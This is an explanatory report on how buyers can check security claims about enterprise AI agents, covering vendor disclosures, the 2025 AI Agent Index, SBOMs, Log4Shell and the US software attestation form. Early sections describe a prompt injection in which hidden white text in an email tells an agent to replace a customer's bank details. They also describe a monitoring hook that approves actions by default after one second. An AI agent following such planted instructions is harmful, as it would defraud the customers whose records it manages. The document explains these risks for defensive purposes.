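# Attestation and disclosure requirements for security controls in enterprise AI agents

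## What buyers of AI agents are told about security

An enterprise AI agent is a product for organisations in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, acts through tools, accounts and data that the buyer has given it access to. A chatbot drafts a reply to a customer, while an agent can also send it, change the customer's record and issue a refund. Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and HubSpot all sell agents, often as add-ons to business software the buyer already uses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al.) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

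The access that makes an AI agent useful also lets it do damage, so vendors advertise security controls, which are measures that prevent, limit or record harm. Buyers can rarely check these controls. Buyers of ordinary software have had the same problem for decades, and governments, standards bodies and large customers have responded with attestation and disclosure requirements. These require a vendor to publish information about its product, sign a statement about its controls or let an outsider examine them. Some of these requirements are beginning to apply to AI agents.

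### What vendors claim, and what a buyer can see

A hypothetical wholesaler buys an agent that reads email sent to its sales address and updates its customer records. When a customer writes to say it has moved, the agent changes the customer's delivery address and sends a confirmation. But anyone can write to the sales address. An attacker could send what looks like an ordinary order and hide in it, in white text on a white background, an instruction to replace another customer's bank details with the attacker's own.

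Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words are commands.

The wholesaler's vendor would probably claim six safeguards.

| Safeguard | The vendor's claim | What the wholesaler can see for itself |
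|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can edit contact details but cannot delete or export records | Most of it: its own administrator sets the permissions and can try a forbidden action |
| Human approval | The agent waits for an employee before it changes bank details | That the agent waits in the cases the wholesaler tries, though perhaps not by every route to the same change |
| Prompt injection defences | A filter blocks hostile instructions in email | Only whether the filter stops the attacks the wholesaler thinks of sending |
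| Isolation | A hijacked agent cannot reach other systems or other customers' data | Almost nothing, since the agent runs on the vendor's servers |
| Logging | A log records every message read and every change made | The entries themselves, which it can compare with the changed records; an unlogged reading leaves no trace |
| Data retention limits | The company that supplies the language model keeps no copy of the emails | Nothing: any deletion happens on another company's machines |

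The wholesaler can see most about controls in its own systems and least about those run by the vendor's suppliers. The same is true of real products. Salesforce promises that outside model providers retain none of its customers' data. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* explains that this promise depends on agreements with providers such as OpenAI, so a customer is relying on a contract between two other companies. On prompt injection, Microsoft describes the built-in protection in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as ensuring that malicious inputs or actions are "detected and blocked". Read literally, this promises complete success, which a buyer could not confirm by testing an agent with a few hostile emails.

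### Kinds of evidence

The kinds of evidence a vendor can offer differ mainly in who checks them. Disclosure is information that a vendor publishes or gives to buyers, whether or not anyone has checked it. The web page about the wholesaler's agent is disclosure, and so is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In a self-attestation, the vendor signs a statement that it meets stated requirements. The vendor still checks itself, but a false signed statement about specific requirements is easier to punish than a vague claim in a brochure.

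In third-party attestation, an outside assessor signs an opinion on whether the vendor's statement is true. Buyers of business software most often see this in a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. A certificate is a document or mark from an outside body that has found a vendor or product to meet a published standard. In a test, the vendor, a hired firm or the buyer runs or attacks the product and reports what happened.

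In cryptographic attestation, software or hardware produces a digitally signed record of what someone built or what code is running, and a program on the buyer's computer verifies the signature. The buyer still has to trust whoever controls the signing key, who may be the vendor.

Standards bodies use some of these words more strictly. In the international vocabulary ISO/IEC 17000, which the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X reproduces in *Attestation*, an attestation is a statement that a vendor or product has fulfilled "specified requirements", and a note adds that this statement "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". An attestation therefore covers only the requirements it is based on. If the wholesaler's vendor honestly attests to a list of requirements that omits prompt injection, the attestation is still irrelevant to the white-type email.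 The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also distinguishes testing, inspection and audit, which establish facts, from attestation, which is a statement someone then makes about those facts.

### Existing, running and working

Sales material tends to combine three claims: that a control exists, that it is running in the version the customer uses, and that it works against an attacker. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* requires assessors to check much the same things separately, by determining whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

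Salesforce lists data masking among the safeguards for its AI products but has switched it off for Agentforce, its agent product. Masking is part of a set of safeguards called the Trust Layer, and it replaces personal details with stand-ins before a request reaches the language model. Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* includes configurable masking in its list of safeguards, and the German news site heise online, in *Salesforce*, likewise reported that the Trust Layer removes personal information before an outside model receives it. However, Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that the company disabled masking for Agentforce because it slowed the agents and interfered with their planning, and many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent searching for accounts similar to a given one needs the details that masking hides. Salesforce relies instead on its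 agreements with model providers and on the limits that customers set on an agent's data and actions.

Disabling data masking for agents may well have been a sensible tradeoff, and Salesforce did disclose it, but the notice is easy to miss. *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, a Salesforce training page, lists masking among the features that protect customers' data, and only a later paragraph adds that it is "currently disabled for agents". A buyer who read only the list would have thought that masking applied to its agents.

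A control can also fail while it is running. Copilot Studio lets a customer connect an outside monitoring system, which receives the agent's planned actions and can block them. As Microsoft described the feature at its public preview, the monitor had one second to respond, and if it didn't, the agent went ahead as though the monitor had approved. A slow or overloaded monitor could therefore let a harmful action through. Human approval can fail too. Attackers may exploit people's trust in an agent to obtain unsafe approvals, a risk Microsoft includes in its summary of the main agent risks identified by the security non-profit OWASP. An employee at the wholesaler who confirms eighty address changes a day will probably confirm a fraudulent one as well.

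Each kind of evidence suits some of these claims better than others. A disclosure or self-attestation usually supports the claim that a control exists. Cryptographic attestation can establish which code is running, but not whether that code resists attack. A test gives direct evidence of whether a control works, but only against the attacks the testers tried and only for the version they tested. Vendors often replace the underlying model, so a good result from March may describe a version that customers stopped using in April.

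### Why insecure products can pass for secure ones

If buyers cannot tell whether a security control works or is only described, a vendor gains little by building one that works. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, analyzed this problem in used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, applied the argument to security products. Anderson's example is a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. A buyer who thinks the two equally likely will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, and once buyers notice that they are getting only lemons, the price falls to $1,000.

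Akerlof showed that trade can stop altogether when there are many grades of quality. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, less than the price. Above 2, every owner sells, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So nobody buys at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

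The market for agents has not collapsed, since companies buy agents for what they do and treat security as one consideration among several. The milder result still applies, in that a vendor that spends a year isolating its agent cannot charge for the work if a rival can make the same claim on its website without doing it. Akerlof argued that guarantees, brand names and licensing counteract the problem, and Microsoft and Salesforce do have reputations to lose. But a vendor's reputation suffers only when customers find out about failures, and the wholesaler might never learn that its agent had sent a customer list to a stranger.

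One objection is that sellers know no more than buyers do. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, made this case against Anderson and called the result a market for silver bullets. It mentions a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, regardless of its spending or how many incidents it had seen. The post concedes that this fits either theory, since the survey shows only that companies cannot judge their own defences. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore partly agree with the objection, writing that in many cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is. The objection seems to apply to prompt injection, for imitative and careful products alike, because a vendor can try every attack it knows of, sign an attestation in good faith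 and still be wrong. Testing can catch such honest mistakes as well as lies, while penalties for lying do little about the mistakes.

How much a signature is worth can be put in numbers. The figures here are invented. Of 100 vendors, 40 have a working control against prompt injection and 60 do not. Of those with a working control, 95% sign an attestation that they have one, which makes 38 vendors. Of the rest, 60% sign too, out of dishonesty or optimism, which makes 36. A buyer looking at a signature is looking at one of 74 vendors, of whom 38 have a control that works, so the chance is 51%. Before seeing any signature it was 40%. In general, if *w* is the share of vendors with a working control, *s* the share of those who sign and *f* the share of the others who sign, then

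chance that a signed control works = *ws* / (*ws* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

Suppose that checks cut *f*, the share of vendors without a working control who sign anyway, from 60% to 10%. Only 6 such vendors then sign, and the chance that a signer has a working control rises to 38 in 44, or 86%. The value of the signature depends almost entirely on *f*. The chance also depends on how common working controls are, so even a well-policed attestation leaves the buyer unsure about a control that few vendors have got to work. If only 10 vendors in 100 had one, the same checks would bring the chance to just 51%, the same as with unchecked signatures when 40 had one.

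Whether checks lower *f* depends partly on who pays for them. Anderson compared the Orange Book, an early set of US security criteria under which the government evaluated products it meant to use itself, with the later European scheme ITSEC and the international Common Criteria, under which the vendor pays a commercial laboratory. A paying vendor has reason to look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. These cases don't give a failure rate, because they are one expert's experience of disputes, where things had presumably already gone wrong.

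### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues' index, which covers 30 products as of 31 December 2025, is the best count of what agent vendors publish. The project's website, AI Agent Index, still lists this edition as current, so its latest data are nearly a year old.

The researchers used language models to search for candidates and found 95. To enter the index, a product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a goal, be able to change its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general in purpose and usable without software engineering, and to show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Of the 30 in the index, 12 are chat products, five work through a browser and 13 are enterprise agents, including Copilot Studio, Agentforce and ServiceNow's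 AI Agents.

Seven of the authors then used public material to fill in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Each coded the same fields for every agent to keep the coding consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They did not test any product. In the index, "None found" means that they found no public information, while "None" means confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries; 23% responded, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

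Developers had published agent-specific system cards, which describe how a system behaves and how its maker evaluated it, for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Eight of the 45 fields recorded for each agent concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (isolation), risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Of the 240 safety fields across all 30 agents, 135 were empty. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers consider safety dealt with once they have covered the language model inside the agent. The permissions, tools and memory built around the model, where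 most of the wholesaler's six safeguards would operate, get much less attention.

Enterprise agents did worst, with 69 of 104 safety fields empty (66%), compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The order of the first two is not very firm, because the Cambridge announcement in February 2026, four months before the conference version of the paper, gave browser agents a slightly larger share of empty fields (64%) than enterprise agents (63%). The gap between these two groups and chat products appears in both versions.

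For seven of the 13 enterprise agents in the index, public documentation describes guardrails that customers can set up, but no isolation. For many of them, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Six, including Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, often start work on a trigger such as a new email and finish it without human involvement, as the wholesaler's agent does. Four agents in the index run autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and three of these are enterprise products, from HubSpot, IBM and n8n.

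HubSpot's Breeze agents show what enterprise vendors tend to offer instead of safety results. HubSpot cites SOC 2 and compliance with privacy law. It also reports that an outside firm carried out a penetration test (a simulated break-in), but gives neither the method nor the findings. Breeze agents require human approval by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it. Customers configure much of the agent themselves, so they are largely responsible for agent-specific safeguards, even though they cannot inspect the underlying model.

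All of this measures only what vendors publish, so a product with empty fields may be more secure than one with full ones. One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and a blank there may mean there have been none. Vendors also share some documents, especially SOC 2 reports, only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and an index of public material cannot count those. A large bank negotiating a contract may well see test results that are unknown to the wholesaler choosing from the same vendor's website.

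## Software bills of materials

Almost all software contains parts that the vendor did not write. When researchers find a flaw in one of these parts, a buyer that has a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product it uses can look up which products contain the flawed part. Governments have promoted SBOMs for years, and researchers have compared tens of thousands of them with the software they describe.

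### What an SBOM contains

Suppose the wholesaler also runs a stock-control program on its own server. The program's vendor built it with a search library, and that library in turn uses Log4j, a free component from the Apache Software Foundation that writes logs for programs in the Java language. The SBOM has an entry for each of these parts. The entry for Log4j might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
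|---|---|---|
| Producer | Apache Software Foundation | Knowing whom to ask about a flaw |
| Name and version | log4j-core, 2.14.1 | Most flaws affect only some versions |
| Identifier | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 | Looking the component up in a database of flaws |
| Hash | A string of 64 characters | Checking that a file is the one listed |
| Dependency link | The search library uses log4j-core | Finding which part of the product has to change |

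Names alone are a poor way to match components, because one tool may list "log4j" where another lists "Apache Log4j Core". The identifier therefore includes the component's name, its version and the public repository it came from (here Maven, the main one for Java). A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. The wholesaler can compute the hash of the file on its server and compare it with the one in the SBOM.

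If a vendor chooses a search library that depends on Log4j, the library is a direct dependency and Log4j is a transitive dependency, which the vendor may not know it has. The links between entries in a software bill of materials let a buyer trace transitive dependencies through several layers.

The two dominant file formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. According to ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey of 334 organisations by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 44% use CycloneDX and 29% use SPDX. An SBOM's contents can also depend on when the vendor makes it. MITRE's *Leveraging SBOMs Throughout the Enterprise SDLC* (2026) distinguishes between SBOMs made from source code, during the build (when tools turn source code into a working program) and from the deployed product, among other types. An SBOM made from source code may list the components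 the developers asked for rather than those that ended up in the product.

An SBOM does not describe what software is allowed to do. For example, an SBOM for the wholesaler's agent could name the library that reads email without showing whether the agent may change bank details. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) calculated that an SBOM-style view exposes only 10.5% of the risk categories it modelled for agents.

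### Log4Shell, from announcement to patch

Advocates of SBOMs usually cite Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public on 10 December 2021. Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch data from another computer, and could then run code it received. Programs routinely log what users type, so an attacker could take over a server by typing the right text into a search box. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* reports that the flaw affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8% of the Maven repository.

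The public advisory named log4j-core and a range of versions ending at 2.14.1. If the wholesaler had stored an SBOM for every product it ran, its response would have started with an automated search of the SBOMs for those versions. The search would have shown that the stock-control program included an affected version through its search library. Staff could then have cut the server off from the internet while they asked the vendor whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in that product.

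Vendors can answer that question in a standard format, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A VEX statement names a product and a flaw and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A vendor might state that its product is not affected because it never calls the vulnerable code. If the product is affected, the vendor replaces the component, tests the result and releases a new version with a new SBOM. The wholesaler then installs that version and searches again. Buyers had to do this more than once for Log4Shell, because Apache's first fix was incomplete and Apache released several more versions that month.

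An SBOM speeds up only the search for affected software. Patching that software can break a working system. HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board Makes Security Hygiene, Software Ecosystem Recommendations* quotes the Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, describing the installation of Log4j upgrades as "itself a risk decision". One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its Log4j response.

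Finding vulnerable code was a bottleneck, though. The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, and its *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary* reports that many companies could not quickly find where they had such code. *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make 'SBOM' functional* (Friedman, 2022) reports that the board spoke with groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, but none reported having used them to identify vulnerable software. FedScoop reported more broadly that none of the nearly 80 organisations had used software inventories to find Log4j, and that some had no SBOMs at all because data formats were not yet standardised. Log4Shell is therefore weak evidence for or against SBOMs, because few organisations were in a position to use them and the claim that they would have helped rests on what organisations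 could have done.

### From a failed bill to a rule for medical devices

Congress first considered requiring SBOMs in December 2014, in the Cyber Supply Chain Management and Transparency Act. The bill, which never came to a vote, would have required companies selling software to federal agencies to list the software's third-party and open-source components. In 2018 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, began a voluntary process led by Allan Friedman. Vendors, buyers and security researchers worked out what an SBOM should contain, and hospitals and device makers ran a trial as part of the process.

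Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, which followed the SolarWinds attack on federal agencies, made SBOMs part of federal purchasing policy and gave NTIA 60 days to define their minimum contents. NTIA's 2021 minimum elements had seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, SBOM author and creation time. Only direct dependencies had to be listed.

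Medical devices have the longest-running compulsory SBOM regime of any product market. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to cover "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since 29 March 2023, a company that wants to sell one must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM listing its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The company must also submit a plan for handling flaws discovered after sale, and provide updates. Until October 2023, the FDA generally did not refuse applications over missing documents.

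Section 524B is much harder to ignore than a purchasing guideline, because a manufacturer cannot sell the device without going through the FDA. But it does not cover devices that were already in hospitals, unless the manufacturer changes one enough to need a new application. It requires manufacturers to submit the SBOM to the FDA. FDA guidance recommends that they also give it to users, but a hospital may still have to ask for it.

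### The 2026 minimum elements

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later took over NTIA's work, and on 29 July 2026 CISA and 17 partner agencies from the US and abroad replaced the 2021 list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds ten fields to the original seven. Three describe the component: its hash, the algorithm that produced the hash, and its licence. The other seven describe the SBOM itself: the author's signature, the name and version of the file format, the name and version of the tool, the version of the SBOM, and the stage of development at which the author made it. The document creates no legal requirements, but buyers can write its elements into contracts.

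Under the new list, an SBOM should now cover all components, including transitive ones at any depth. If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. This distinction is useful to a buyer because not knowing what is in a product and refusing to disclose it are different problems. A buyer may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

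The cryptographic signature shows who issued the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is correct. Signed build records, covered in a later section, come closer to showing that. CISA places confirming accuracy and completeness outside the scope of the minimum elements, and suggests that buyers use other tools to look for unlisted components. But it also wants buyers to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect a product if the SBOM does not list the flawed component, which is safe only if the list is complete.

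SBOMs are also harder to use for cloud services, which matters for agents because most run on the vendor's servers. A vendor may update a cloud service many times a day, and CISA warns that sending a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both sides. It suggests that buyers could fetch snapshots automatically instead. Even with a current SBOM, the wholesaler could not patch its agent or check the hashes of files it has no access to, but it could ask the vendor a better-informed question. For AI, CISA points to a separate list that it published with G7 partners in May 2026.

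### How accurate SBOMs are

SBOM tools often list different packages for the same software. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects in October 2024 and again a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs. In the first round, average agreement between pairs of tools on which packages a project contained was 7.84% for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. The gaps persisted in the second round, and new versions of a tool often gave different results from old ones. Every tool filled in the fields that the file formats require, but five of the six left the supplier blank for most packages, so a file can pass a format check and still lack information the government asked for.

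Part of the problem is what the tools have to work with. Many projects contain only a manifest, in which developers list the packages they want and the range of versions they will accept. A lock file, by contrast, records every package that was installed, with its exact version. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, gave two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, lock files from projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. They measured agreement as

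*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either. If one tool lists ten components and the other eight, with four in common, the score is 4/14, or 29%. With lock files it was 100% in every project, and both lists matched the lock files exactly.

This fix does not work everywhere. Zhou and colleagues excluded JavaScript's npm because both tools returned empty SBOMs from its lock files. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. Even with lock files, Syft found 43.78% of the JavaScript dependencies and Trivy found 32.71%, while a third tool, cdxgen, found at least 98.72%. Without lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs.

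Low coverage can be deliberate. The lock files also list packages that developers use only for testing, and a tool may leave these out because they are not part of the finished product. Prado and colleagues conclude that most of the differences come from such choices, which the standards leave open. But a buyer who receives only the SBOM cannot tell whether a package is missing because it never shipped or because the tool overlooked it. CISA justified its stricter 2026 list partly by saying that tools have improved enough that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". Results from Wang's and Prado's teams suggest that this expectation is premature, at least for SBOMs that popular tools make from source code.

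Published SBOMs have similar gaps. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes et al., 2026) collected the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. None met the 2021 minimum, because all lacked supplier information. The omission doesn't stop a buyer from looking up flaws, and GitHub's SBOMs matched more known flaws than those of other tools in nearly all the languages. Few projects store an SBOM alongside their code. *Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) found about 78,000 distinct SBOM files in 94 million public repositories.

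### Who uses them

Organisations have been slower to adopt SBOMs than early surveys predicted. The Linux Foundation's *State of Software Bill of Materials* forecast that 88% of organisations would use them in 2023. At the end of 2025, 78% of ENISA's respondents had started adopting them, but 44% were still in a pilot or limited phase and only 9% had a mature, automated process. These figures probably overstate adoption among organisations generally, because about two-thirds of respondents came from organisations with more than 250 employees, and most faced the EU's coming SBOM requirement.

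Organisations are also more likely to make an SBOM than to receive a good one. *SBOM Adoption in 2026*, a ThreatCluster news summary whose other figures match ENISA's, reports that 29% of organisations get comprehensive SBOMs from their suppliers. Those who do use SBOMs seem to use them often. *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), a study based on surveys and interviews, identified 31 people who consumed SBOMs, 11 of them daily and nine weekly, though this is a small group of enthusiasts. *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) found that 86.2% of practitioners agreed that the benefits outweighed the costs, but that organisations generally neglected to validate the data.

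### Whether SBOMs improve security

No published study appears to isolate the effect of SBOMs on how fast organisations patch or how often attackers breach them. CISA states that SBOMs significantly improve response time, but cites no study. A simple comparison of users with non-users would not isolate the effect, because organisations that keep SBOMs tend to be large and well staffed and would probably patch faster anyway. The medical device rule allows a better comparison because it took effect on a known date and did not apply to older devices. Researchers could compare how quickly manufacturers fixed the same flaw in devices covered by the rule and in older ones, though newer devices are also easier to update.

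The case for SBOMs therefore rests on a plausible mechanism. A company with good SBOMs for its 200 products can search them for Log4j in minutes instead of asking 200 vendors and waiting for the answers. CISA compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients, which does not make food safe but which someone with an allergy needs. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduces a SecurityWeek interview in which Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs, discusses why knowing what is inside software is only the beginning.

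Critics point to the number of false alarms. Zhou and colleagues ran two scanners on accurate SBOMs for 16 projects and checked the results by hand. Of the 113 reported flaws, 104 (92%) were false alarms, mostly because the program never used the vulnerable code. In the study's larger sample, scanners flagged about 11 flaws per project, counting only projects with at least one. At the same error rate, a buyer with 100 such products would face some 1,100 alerts, about 90 of them real. Less accurate SBOMs add to the confusion. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools reported anywhere from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies in one application.

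VEX is the standard response to these false alarms, since it lets a vendor tell all its customers at once which alerts to ignore. But Zhou and colleagues object that VEX only communicates the results of an analysis, which someone still has to do. It is also a self-attestation, so a vendor that doesn't want to issue a patch can declare its product unaffected, and few buyers could prove otherwise. Software can do part of this analysis by checking which functions a program calls, which removed 61.9% of the false alarms in their study. However, this check requires knowing which function contains the flaw, and public databases often don't record that.

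Some vendors object to SBOMs because a list of components might help attackers and competitors. The security risk is probably small for products that customers install, since attackers can examine the files themselves or try an exploit on every server they find, as many did with Log4Shell. The risk is greater for cloud services, whose components outsiders cannot see. Vendors can share an SBOM without publishing it. CISA's guidance allows them to restrict access and withhold details as long as they disclose that they have done so, but each restriction leaves the buyer with less to check.

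The remaining complaint is that nobody reads SBOMs, which is true of many buyers. A wholesaler without security staff will not search them when the next vulnerability like Log4Shell is disclosed. A vendor may still benefit from making one. In the Linux Foundation's survey, the main benefit producers reported was that developers better understood their own software's dependencies. A vendor that finds Log4j in its product this way can fix it before any customer asks.

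## The US government's secure software attestation form

An SBOM lists what is in a product, but not how carefully the vendor protected the product while building it. Attackers exploited the build process at SolarWinds, which sells network management software. In February 2020, an attacker began injecting hidden code into a file that later went out with updates to the company's Orion program, according to GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. Because the update came from the real vendor, customers who installed it promptly were following security advice.

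The US government responded by making vendors sign a statement about how they develop software. The requirement took three years to come into force and lasted about 19 months.

### From an executive order to a form

Executive Order 14028 required NIST to identify practices that would make the software supply chain safer, and required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make federal agencies comply with them. NIST produced the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of practices in four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice consists of numbered tasks, such as PO.5.1, which is to separate and protect every environment involved in developing software.

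In September 2022, OMB turned this guidance into a purchasing rule with memo M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). The memo told agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following the practices. Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software, a NIST category that includes operating systems and security tools, and 365 days for the rest. Requesting an SBOM was optional. Because the requirement applied to agencies, a vendor that refused to sign broke no rule but could lose the sale.

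OMB postponed the first deadline two days before it was due to take effect. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2023), also known as M-23-16, tied both deadlines to the approval of a standard form that CISA was still drafting. CISA released the form on 11 March 2024, and the deadlines moved to June and September of that year.

### What the vendor signed

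The signer attested that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use" of a set of practices from the SSDF. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) groups these practices under four numbered clauses.

| Clause | What the vendor states | What a buyer could test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build environment | It separates and protects the systems it uses to write and build software, audits access to them, enforces multi-factor login, limits risky tools, encrypts sensitive data such as passwords, and monitors for attacks | Almost nothing from outside |
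| 2. Source code | It makes a good-faith effort, with automated tools or something comparable, to secure its own code and third-party components | Whether an installed product contains components with known flaws |
| 3. Provenance | It keeps records of where its own code and third-party components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible" | Whether the vendor can produce the records, and whether they match the installed files |
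| 4. Vulnerability checks | It looks for flaws continually and before each release, has a policy for dealing with those it finds, and runs a programme for outsiders to report flaws | Whether the reporting programme exists and answers; not the internal checks |

The first clause bears most directly on SolarWinds, and it is the one buyers could test least. Even where a test was possible, the wording made it hard to show that a vendor had failed to comply. A scan might find a known flaw in a product, such as an old version of Log4j, but the vendor had promised only a good-faith effort to manage such flaws and a policy for addressing them.

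The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign the form. A wilfully false statement could be a federal crime, and a later section covers what happens to contractors that make false security claims. One signature could cover a single product or everything the company made. It also bound the vendor for future versions until it told agencies that its practices had changed. Vendors therefore did not need a new form for every update, but an agency might rely for years on a statement that nobody had revisited.

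A vendor could submit an outside assessment instead of signing the form, provided the assessment covered every element of the form. The assessor had to be certified by FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency official. M-22-18 let agencies require such an assessment for critical products, but otherwise the vendor decided whether to use one. The vendor could choose among approved assessors, which left some of the incentive problem that Anderson described in commercial evaluation laboratories.

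A vendor that lacked one of the practices could still sell to the government for a while. It had to name the practice, document what it did instead to reduce the risk, and submit a plan for closing the gap. If the agency was satisfied, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for an extension. Otherwise it had to stop using it. *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations* (Higgins and Bradley, 2024) shows how the Commerce Department applied the rule to new purchases of critical software. If a vendor could neither attest nor offer other documents, staff first had to look for a different product. If none existed, they could request a waiver. The purchase was then paused until OMB replied, and cancelled if OMB refused. The procedures cover missing forms at length but include no step for checking whether a completed form is true.

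Several kinds of software were exempt:

- software that agencies developed themselves
- open-source software that an agency obtained directly and free of charge
- other free, publicly available software, such as web browsers, because users of free products have no chance to negotiate with the producer
- software from before 14 September 2022 that had not since had a major new version, unless the vendor updated it continuously, as cloud services do
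- third-party components inside a product

The last exemption matters most for a flaw like Log4Shell, because nobody had to collect an attestation from the makers of Log4j. Young argued that the producer of the finished product was in the best position to secure it, so clauses 2 and 3 made that producer responsible for how it handled third-party code.

### A repository with no public figures

CISA built a website where vendors could file the form once for all agencies. CISA's *Repository for Software Attestations and Artifacts (RSAA) User Guide* (2024) describes a fairly simple document store, where a vendor created a record for its product, uploaded the signed form as a PDF and could add supporting evidence. Staff at any agency could see what vendors had filed with other agencies. The government's data catalogue lists the repository's contents as non-public, so a private buyer such as the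 wholesaler could read a vendor's form only if the vendor shared it.

No public figures appear to exist for how many vendors filed, how many agencies refused software or how often anyone audited a form. OMB had planned to start collecting numbers on non-compliant products, extensions and waivers by June 2024. The GAO report found that agencies had fully completed 16 of the 17 software supply chain requirements it examined in Executive Order 14028. However, it assessed whether officials had carried out tasks such as issuing guidance, and it came out before the first deadline for collecting forms.

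The available survey evidence is weak. Mistry (2024), in *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form*, reports that fewer than one in five affected companies were ready a month before the June deadline, and that 65% of respondents had never heard of Executive Order 14028. The survey covered just over 100 people at a security conference, and Mistry's employer, Lineaje, sells software supply chain products. Many respondents may have worked for companies with no federal customers.

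The official estimate for completing each form was 3 hours and 20 minutes, including time to gather information but not to adopt the practices. That looks low for a statement that could expose its signer to prosecution. A chief executive who signed after three hours would be relying mostly on trust, because having engineers confirm each item first would take much longer.

### Checks that never started

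In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), acknowledged the weakness of relying on signed attestations. It states that some vendors commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software", but doesn't give a number or name any companies.

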